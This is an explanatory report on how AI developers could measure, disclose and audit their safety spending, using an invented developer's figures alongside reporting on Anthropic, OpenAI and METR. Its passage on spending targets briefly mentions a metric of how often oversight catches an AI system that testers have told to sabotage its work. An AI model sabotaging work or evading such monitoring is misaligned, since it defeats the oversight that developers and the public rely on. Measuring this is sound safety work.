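| What did the business give up? | Opportunity cost | $34m to $360m, if a release slips by six weeks |

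The opportunity cost can be stated as slower progress instead of dollars. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from an AI safety research group, gives the developer's speed of progress as one possible measure, so a safety precaution might be counted as, say, a 20% slowdown. For the invented developer, moving 5% of its research compute to safety slows progress by about 2.6%. This measure avoids a sales forecast but still requires a guess about how computing power affects the speed of research.

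### Why one figure isn't enough

Suppose three developers have the same pay scales as the invented developer. In July, the first leaves its safety work as it is, the second moves 100 engineers to safety, and the third hires 100 people for safety.

| What the developer does | Marginal cost, July to December | Fully loaded cost of the added work |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Moves 100 engineers and replaces none | $0 | $60m |
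| Hires 100 people | $60m | $60m |

If all three developers published only marginal cost, readers couldn't distinguish the one that moved 100 engineers to safety work from the one that did nothing. A company that wanted to report a high figure would also have a reason to hire newcomers for safety instead of moving its most experienced people.

If the two developers published only fully loaded cost, the one that moved its engineers would look the same as the one that hired, and could present existing spending as new. The difference matters because moving the engineers took 100 people away from building more capable models, while hiring took none. Someone who wants AI development to slow down might prefer the transfer, and someone who wants more people working in AI safety might prefer the hiring.

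Readers can tell all three apart if they have both figures. The developer should put both figures and the period they cover in one sentence, because journalists will reword whatever it publishes, as Ghaffary did with Anthropic's 6%.

### Getting from $42m to $619m

The table below shows how the marginal cost of $42m relates to the total of $619m. It starts with the extra spending and ends at the research expense in the developer's accounts.

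| The invented developer, full year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra spending caused by the decision (marginal cost) | $42m |
| Less: replacement hires, who do no safety work | −$12m |
| Plus: redirected staff | $60m |
| Plus: redirected computing power | $175m |
| **Safety work added by the decision, fully loaded** | **$265m** |
| Plus: staff already on safety | $144m |
| Plus: computing power already on safety | $210m |
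| **All safety spending, fully loaded** | **$619m** |
| Plus: all other research and development, including the replacement hires | $9,423m |
| **Research and development expense in the accounts** | **$10,042m** |

The $42m and the $619m both include the $30m rent for the extra computing power, but nothing else is in both. The other $12m of new money pays for the replacements, so it is subtracted near the top of the table and added back near the bottom. Auditors check the last line, so if the developer exaggerates its safety spending, it has to understate its other research by the same amount.

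Changing the hiring baseline doesn't affect the $265m. If the developer would have hired 15 of the 20 replacements anyway, the first line falls to $33m and the second to −$3m, but the subtotal stays the same.

Other baselines need more care. Suppose the developer had been about to dismiss ten of the 100 engineers. Keeping them adds $5m of pay to the marginal cost, bringing it to $47m, so the line for redirected staff has to fall to $55m to avoid counting that pay twice. The table should also show savings on a separate line. If the transfer let the developer cancel a $3m contract for other research, the marginal cost would be $39m, and the table would have to add the $3m back to reach $265m. The table should not include income lost to a delay.

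The next year's table will change even if nobody else moves, because the engineers and the redirected computing power will count for 12 months instead of six. If the developer also keeps the rented machines all year and its prices don't change, safety spending will rise by 43%, to $884m. The marginal cost against the original baseline will be $80m, with $20m for the replacements and $60m for rent. A developer that published only its yearly totals could present the 43% rise as a second increase in effort, even though it comes from the first increase lasting a full year.

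### What to publish with the figures

The table needs notes, or readers won't know what it measures. The invented developer's could be quite short.

| Item | The invented developer's note |
|---|---|
| Definition of safety | Core safety work only, under a written rule; dual-purpose training and security on separate lines |
| Baseline | No transfers, replacement hires or rentals, according to a hiring plan approved before July |
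| Staff | 170 staff-years; 120 people on 1 January, 100 moved in, none moved out, 220 on 31 December |
| Computing power | About 203 million accelerator hours, including 11 million rented |
| Price of computing power | $2.00 an hour, the average contract cost including idle time; rentals at the invoice price |
| Allocation base | Overhead of $400m, divided by headcount |
| Cash and non-cash parts | $242m in cash, $102m in stock, $275m in depreciation |
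| Ranges | $33m to $42m for marginal cost; $606m to $632m for all safety spending |
| Transfers out of safety | None this year; next review in June |
| Changes of method | None, so no earlier years to restate |

Staff-years no longer measure well how much research a team does, because AI agents now do a lot of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. At that rate, the invented developer's 170 staff-years would come with about 1,000 agent-years.

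Adding agents' hours to engineers' hours would make little sense, since the two aren't equivalent. People also struggle to keep up with agents' output. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all of it. The statement should count agents under computing power.

The cash figure depends on whether the developer owns its machines. The $242m assumes that it owns everything except the rented capacity, and that five-sevenths of the cost of its own machines is depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years of use. If it leased them all and paid as it went, the cash figure would be $517m for the same work. The other $102m of non-cash cost comes from staff taking 60% of their pay in stock. Readers need this split to know how much money left the company this year, but it doesn't measure how much safety work the company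 did.

A range should cover what the developer couldn't measure or doesn't know. The invented developer's marginal cost is a range because it isn't sure whether it would have hired 15 of the replacements anyway. Its total is also a range because it estimated staff time from a survey with 10,000 answers. But the developer knows both the contract price and the market price of its computing power, so it should pick one and say which it used. If it widened the range to include both, readers would think it was unsure of its own bills.

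Transfers out of safety are easy to leave out because developers don't announce them. If 40 of the 100 engineers had gone back on 1 October, the developer's July announcement that 100 people had moved would still have been true, but the year's total would have been 160 staff-years instead of 170, with 180 safety staff at the end of the year instead of 220.

Restating earlier years matters most when the price of computing changes. Suppose the developer had left idle time out of its first statement, charged safety $1.60 an hour for its own machines, and reported $542m. If it then switched to $2.00 and reported $884m for the second year, its safety spending would seem to have risen by 63%. Restating the first year at $2.00 gives $619m, which makes the rise 43%.

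### Two announcements of the same transfer

Most people will only ever see the announcement. In December the invented developer could write:

> This year we committed an additional $265m to making AI safe. Our safety team grew by 83%, and almost 11% of our technical staff now work on safety.

The numbers are all correct, but most readers would think the company had found $265m of new money and hired a lot of people. They wouldn't learn that the engineers came from other research, or that the 11% is a year-end share.

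An adequate version is longer:

> On 1 July we moved 100 engineers and 5% of our research computing power from model development to safety work. Together they cost $235m over six months, which we would otherwise have spent on model development. We also rented $30m of extra computing power for safety, and spent $12m on 20 new employees to fill some of the posts the engineers left. The decision therefore raised our total spending by $42m. Safety work cost $619m this year, or 6.2% of our research and development expense. No engineers have gone back so far. We will review the transfer in June and report any returns. Our full statement explains how we define safety and calculate these figures.

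A press officer will want to cut this statement. The sentence about the $235m is the one most worth keeping, because it shows how large the transfer was and that the money wasn't new. If the developer expected the transfer to delay a model, the statement should say so too.

Anthropic's November announcement, as Mathur reports it, was better than the misleading version because it said where the first group of staff had come from and who had already moved. To meet the standard of the longer version, Anthropic would mainly have to add the number of replacements, the computing power involved, the costs and an expected end date.

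### What developers can already measure

Chan and colleagues' March 2026 paper on measuring research automation proposes 14 metrics. None measures the cost of safety work, but four would supply most of the data needed to calculate it. The paper rates how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive it is to share.

| Data | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
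| Number of researchers, by team | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Computing power, by activity | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |

Even without a full statement, an outsider could estimate safety spending fairly closely from a few published figures. Suppose the invented developer published its research expense of $10.042bn and said that 70% of it was computing power, and that safety used 5.9% of that computing power and 8.5% of staff time. Applying the 5.9% to computing power and the 8.5% to everything else gives about $670m. That is 8% too high, because "everything else" includes $0.6bn of costs that aren't for staff.

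Chan and colleagues expect developers to track their use of computing power closely already, since a large training run needs months of planning and reserved machines. Sorting that use into categories is harder. Their categories mostly follow the stages of development, such as pre-training, evaluation and internal use of AI agents, so a developer would also have to record whether each job was for safety. They suggest using software to tag jobs as staff submit them to a cluster, and to tag the logs of internal agents.

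Anthropic has shown that a company can publish at least one of these numbers, and Soni reports that it will keep publishing its measures regularly. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company believes that any frontier developer could use its own data and outside validation to reproduce Anthropic's index of AI-led research. Safety's share of computing power ought to be no harder to report. But Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods, and developers would first have to agree on a rule for counting dual-purpose work.

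### Secrecy and cost

Developers have a reason to keep some of this confidential. If the invented developer published that its safety work used 192.5 million hours on its own machines, or 5.5% of its research compute, at a cost of $385m, anyone could work out that it had 3.5 billion hours of research compute in total and paid $2.00 per hour. That would show rivals the size of its research effort and cloud companies the price it was used to paying when they negotiated with it.

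A developer could give the hours and the price to an auditor and publish an index instead. If the first year's hours are set to 100, a full year at 8% of the same machines would be 145. Waiting a year before publishing would also help, because the total goes out of date quickly at a company whose computing power doubles every six months. The total may not be much of a secret anyway, since Epoch AI already estimates it for the largest developers.

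Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. This works badly if very few companies report, because with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Totals from five companies protect individual figures better, but the public can't tell from them which company does the most.

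An outside reviewer can also vouch for figures that the public never sees. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR confidential data and kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". But METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

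This arrangement should suit a safety spending statement better than it suited METR's subject. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't weigh for themselves. A spending total needs less interpretation once the definition and method are public, so a reviewer who confirms it is mostly checking records and arithmetic.

Developers also publish sensitive data when they see a reason to. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI shared how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time and called on others to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a rival could probably learn more from it than from a count of safety staff.

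The cost of preparing a statement is a weaker objection for a large developer. Collecting 10,000 survey answers at a minute each takes 167 hours of staff time, or about $100,000 at the invented developer's rates. Five people working all year on labelling jobs, reconciling figures and answering the auditor would cost $6m, or 1% of the safety spending they measure. Chan and colleagues point out that companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes, so much of the data already exists.

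Using the same five people would make no sense for a developer with 30 employees. It could publish only its definition, staff-years and share of computing power, with a flat rate for overhead.

### When spending becomes a target

Publishing the figure could also make developers spend money badly. Redwood Research argues that a "safety budget" is a useful idea when a developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, because a larger budget then buys more safety. But a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will tend to choose whatever satisfies them, and some of the extra effort may go into safety theatre. If the total were published, these groups could simply demand a larger one, and the developer could please them by spending more.

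A developer can also look worse on this total by becoming more efficient. Suppose the invented developer spends $200m a year on monitoring its agents, and its engineers find a way to catch just as many harmful actions for $100m. Its reported safety spending falls by $100m, although nobody is any less safe. If the developer had promised to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety, it would have a reason to keep the expensive system or to find something else to spend $100m on.

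High spending isn't clear evidence of concern about safety either. Redwood Research suggests that a reasonable developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful, because further gains in capability are worth less to it. A market leader might therefore outspend a struggling rival that worries about the risks just as much.

The best protection is to publish measurable results alongside the spending. One metric Chan and colleagues propose is how often a developer's oversight catches an AI system that testers have told to sabotage its work. If the cost of monitoring halves, a catch rate that stays at 90% shows that the developer has become more efficient, while a drop to 70% shows weaker oversight. The test is artificial, though, and doesn't show how often a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

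Interpretability and much of alignment research have no catch rate, and a year of good work may produce nothing usable. Spending and staff-years are poor evidence for them but may be the best available. A developer that wants to make a promise about safety would do better to commit to particular work, such as testing every model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally, than to a percentage of its budget.

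## Checking a reported figure

The hypothetical developer reports that it spent $619m on safety and that its decision had a marginal cost of $42m. The company's own employees prepared these figures and know which answer it would prefer, so anyone relying on the figures has reason to check them. A developer can inflate a safety figure without recording any false numbers, but doing so usually leaves a mismatch in its records.

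| What the developer does | Effect on the figure | Where the mismatch appears |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels a 40-person reliability team as safety | Adds $24m per half-year to the fully loaded cost | The team has a new name but the same people, managers and tasks |
| Assumes no hiring in the baseline, though its plan included 15 of the 20 replacements | Raises the marginal cost from $33m to $42m | The company approved or advertised the posts before the decision |
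| Announces the same 100 transfers in July and December | Readers count 200 people | Safety staff rose by only 100, from 120 to 220 |
| Reports 100 people moving in but not 40 moving out | Overstates year-end safety staff by 40 | The opening count plus arrivals doesn't match the closing payroll |
| Charges safety staff double the normal overhead | Adds $34m | Overhead is $0.4m a person on safety and about $0.18m elsewhere |
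| Samples the week after a big training run ends | Raises safety's share of research compute from 6% to 10% | The logs for other weeks show a lower share |
| Prices idle machines at the market rate | Reports $245m for machines whose use added under $9m to its bills | At that rate, all its research computing would cost $9.8bn, not the $7bn in the accounts |

Relabelling is hard to tell from an honest correction. A company that realises it has never counted the engineers who clean its training data should start counting them, and its safety figure will rise even though nobody's work has changed. An honest company will also add those engineers to its figures for earlier years, so the correction won't look like growth.

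A commitment can sound larger than it is when the estimate of existing spending is too low. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1bn in AI safety over five years, or $200m a year. The lower of the two published totals for Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 is $5.6bn. If only a third of that went to AI research, safety used 6% of the research share, and spending continued at the same rate all year, safety computing alone would cost about $224m a year. Anthropic could then meet the commitment without any new spending, if the $1bn covers all its safety work.

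Double counting is easiest when one announcement follows another. Anthropic's November announcement counted the more than 100 "additional employees", in Mathur's words, separately from the dozens of staff who had already moved. But an engineer who moved to security in April and never went back could be in both the spring count and the "dozens". Nothing public suggests that this happened, and comparing lists of employee ID numbers would settle the question in an afternoon.

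### Evidence from tax breaks and climate aid

Chinese firms had a much clearer incentive to relabel. China's InnoCom programme cut the corporate income tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that met several conditions, including spending a minimum share of sales on research. After a 2008 reform, the minimum was 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the firm's sales.

A firm with sales of 1bn yuan and taxable profit of 100m yuan had to spend 30m yuan on research to cut its tax bill by 10m. If it spent only 25m, it could relabel 5m of administrative costs as research and get the tax cut without doing any more research, but relabelling only 4m would have gained it nothing.

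Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used this sudden jump in the reward, which economists call a notch, to measure how strongly firms responded. Firms' research shares should spread fairly smoothly across the threshold if there is no notch, so a larger bunch of firms just above it shows a stronger response. The researchers also used tax records to check whether other costs fell as reported research rose. An unexplained drop in administrative costs among firms just over the threshold points to relabelling, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) described in an earlier summary as "strategic" behaviour.

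The researchers estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. The incentive also led firms to do more real research. The estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the data, not from inspecting each firm's projects, and it isn't suitable as a standard discount on an AI company's safety figure.

The result for Chinese firms applies best to AI developers that have promised to reach a threshold. A developer that promised 20% draws criticism at 19% and praise at 20%, so a reported 20.3% deserves a closer look than a reported 14%. A developer without a target gains less from relabelling one more project as safety. But the Chinese firms also risked a tax inspection, while a developer that publishes a voluntary safety figure may face no inspection.

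Climate aid is a closer match in some ways, because donor governments label their own projects with the Rio markers and what they gain from a high total is mostly reputation. The charity CARE reassessed 112 projects that donors had reported as helping countries adapt to climate change, and concluded in 2021 that the donors had over-reported adaptation finance by 42%. CARE campaigns for more of this aid, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it could work from project documents and ask people in the countries concerned. An outsider reassessing an AI developer's research projects would find most of the documents confidential.

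AI developers gain reputation when people see them make sacrifices for safety. When the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's record, Amodei replied with a list of steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly to us", in a message that thezvi reproduces. One was a set of biological misuse filters so strict that competitors advertise their own looser ones. A developer could also cite a large safety spending figure to defend its record.

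Amodei wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. If regulators accepted spending as evidence of those improvements, developers would have another reason to inflate the figures they report.

Recruitment probably discourages developers from the crudest exaggeration of their safety spending, because a researcher considering a job on a safety team can ask its members what they do and will soon find out if they mostly fix product bugs.

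### An audit in five steps

An auditor can start with the records that are hardest to alter and leave the questions of judgement until later:

1. **Agree staff-years with payroll.** The invented developer should have paid 120 safety staff for 12 months and 100 for six. That makes 2,040 person-months, or the 170 staff-years it reported. If 12 of the 100 engineers didn't move until 1 September, the total falls to 168.
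2. **Agree accelerator hours with scheduler logs and supplier bills.** A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to machines. Its logs should show about 203 million hours of safety jobs, and the bills should show that the company paid for that much capacity. At $2.80 an hour, $30m of rentals buys about 10.7 million hours, so a claim of 20 million rented hours would need explaining.
3. **Reclassify a random sample of projects** without seeing the company's labels.
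4. **Compare team labels before and after the announcement**, along with each person's manager and tasks.
5. **Look again after six months** to see who has returned to their old work.

The first two steps show that real staff and machines were used on work labeled as safety, but not whether the label was right. In the third step, two reviewers should separately classify each project under the company's written rule. They need the project's design document and job records, with the team's name, the budget code and the company's own label removed. If the reviewers often disagree, the rule is too vague, which more careful auditing won't fix.

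The reviewers should also get some projects that the company didn't label as safety. Otherwise they know that the company labeled every project they see as safety, and the audit can only lower the figure. Developers complain that outside counts miss safety work embedded in other teams, so an audit ought to be able to find that work.

In the fourth step, the auditor might compare the staff directories for June and September. If 25 of the 100 engineers have the same manager, work on the same code and run the same kinds of jobs as before, the developer has probably relabelled $15m of its $60m staff cost. The auditor also has to check people whose label stayed the same, such as the staff who repaired training environments during Anthropic's spring freeze, because their work can still change.

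The last step should be to track individuals, because the total doesn't show who left. If 40 senior engineers who earn $1.5m a year go back to model development and 40 juniors who earn $0.6m replace them, the headcount stays at 220 but annual pay on safety falls by $36m. Anthropic's November transfer included senior technical leaders, so the end of May 2027 would be a good time to check whether those leaders are still working on safety.

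### When 10 of 50 projects fail

Suppose the reviewers take 50 projects at random from those the invented developer labelled safety, and decide that 10 of them aren't. The failure rate is 20%. If the failed projects cost as much on average as the others, the corrected total is:

*$619m × (1 − 0.20) ≈ $495m*

Fifty projects is a small sample. The 95% margin of error for the failure rate is:

*1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) ≈ 11 percentage points*

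The true failure rate is therefore probably between 9% and 31%, which puts safety spending between $427m and $563m. A formula better suited to small samples gives a slightly lower range of about $415m to $550m. Either way, the reported $619m is very likely too high, but the auditor can't tell whether the excess is closer to $60m or $200m. Checking 200 projects instead of 50 would roughly halve the margin of error.

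This calculation counts a two-person interpretability study and a huge training run equally. If the 50 projects cost $100m between them, the cost of the 10 that failed can matter far more than their number:

| The 10 projects that failed | Their cost | Share of the sample's cost | Corrected safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small studies at $0.5m each | $5m | 5% | $588m |
| Ten projects of average cost | $20m | 20% | $495m |
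| One training run at $31m and nine studies at $1m each | $40m | 40% | $371m |

The auditor should therefore weight the projects by cost. But in the last row, most of the correction comes from one training run that a different random sample might have missed. The 11-point margin no longer applies, and the real uncertainty is much larger.

Financial auditors avoid most of this problem by sampling dollars instead of projects. Every dollar of reported spending is equally likely to be chosen, so a $31m project is 31 times as likely to be chosen as a $1m project. If 10 of 50 dollars chosen this way belong to projects that fail, the best estimate is that 20% of the spending fails, and the range of $427m to $563m applies again. A simpler option is to check every project above, say, $10m and a random sample of the rest.

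An auditor can accept part of a project's cost. If a developer counts all of a $60m training run as safety spending, but only $10m of it is for safety requirements, the auditor should disallow the other $50m.

Missed safety work is much harder to measure. The invented developer spent $9,423m on other research and development. If the reviewers sample 50 of those dollars and find that one paid for safety work, they would estimate that 2%, or $188m, is missing from the safety total. But one in 50 is consistent with a missing amount of anywhere from about $30m to nearly $1bn. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus one percentage point would take a sample of about 750 dollars. A company that believes it does a lot of uncounted safety work would do better to label the jobs as it does them than to wait for an auditor to find them.

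### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Financial auditors could easily do the first two steps. They already check payroll and supplier bills, and they know the company's research expense, which the safety figure can't exceed. A company could hire them to carry out a fixed list of checks and report the results, without giving an opinion on whether the company's definition of safety is sensible. Auditors would struggle with the third step, because telling a study of deceptive behaviour from ordinary debugging takes a technical background.

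*Embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems, have that background. The best example of what access is possible is the review that the evaluation group METR published in November. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not what the company spent on safety, but it needed much of the same data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

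*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, includes METR's published list of what it saw. The list covers headcount, the contributions of specific staff, training compute in many areas and spending on running AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a few pieces of data. A reviewer with the same access could do a good part of the five-step audit, but would also need supplier bills and a record of which jobs were for safety to finish it.

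Infobae reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. An informal poll asking staff how much of their time they spend on safety would deserve the same caution.

Access to internal documents also lets a reviewer compare what a company publishes with what it believes. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic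 risk from the models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer could check a spending figure in the same way, by comparing the published total with the one in the chief executive's monthly report.

The public saw much less than METR did. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A spending auditor should insist, before starting, on the right to publish the rate of failed classifications and the corrected total, because that rate would help rivals far less than the research data Anthropic removed.

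McCandlish said that this review was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the programme gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish. A favourable spending audit from one of them would mean little, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

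Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may not meet that standard, since Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but professional rules limit what else the auditors can sell them.

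OpenAI's arrangements would be less useful for checking spending. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes these as short pilots that limit which staff the evaluators can talk to and give them no access to Slack. One group, Apollo Research, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so the evaluators wouldn't check a promise about computing power.

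It is probably best for a financial auditor to check payroll and bills while technical evaluators classify the projects. Six people could classify 50 projects in a week or two if the design documents were in good order. The six-month check needs only a short return visit, but the contract has to provide for it, because a company whose engineers have all gone back to their previous work has little reason to agree to one.

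### Checks that need no access

An outsider can check whether published figures are consistent with each other and with the company's accounts. Safety spending and all other research spending should add up to the research expense, and this year's opening headcount should match last year's closing headcount. If a company announces two transfers to safety, of 150 and 100 people, and its safety staff grows by 120 with no reported departures, at least 130 of the announced transfers are unaccounted for. Those people may have returned to their old teams, left the company or been counted in both announcements.

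Job adverts give some evidence of replacement hiring. A company that moves 100 engineers out of pre-training and then advertises 80 pre-training jobs is probably refilling the posts, although a company growing as fast as Anthropic would advertise many of them anyway.

Public profiles can help show who returned to product teams. If an outsider finds 30 of the 100 engineers on LinkedIn, and six months later 12 of them list a product team again, perhaps 40% have gone back. That estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points, assuming the 30 are typical of the group. They may not be, because people who keep their profiles up to date may differ from those who don't.

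Outsiders cannot check whether machines would otherwise have been idle, what hiring was planned before the decision, or what an engineer on a mixed team worked on in a given week. These facts can also change a marginal or fully loaded figure the most.

Readers can compare a promise with what followed using only the exact wording of both. thezvi compared OpenAI's November agreements with Altman's September pledge that evaluators would have employee-level access, and concluded that the agreements fell short. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agreed. They could judge this because the pledge was specific. Companies can edit their web pages, so it helps to save a dated copy of any safety spending promise when it appears, including the definition of safety and the total each percentage is based on.
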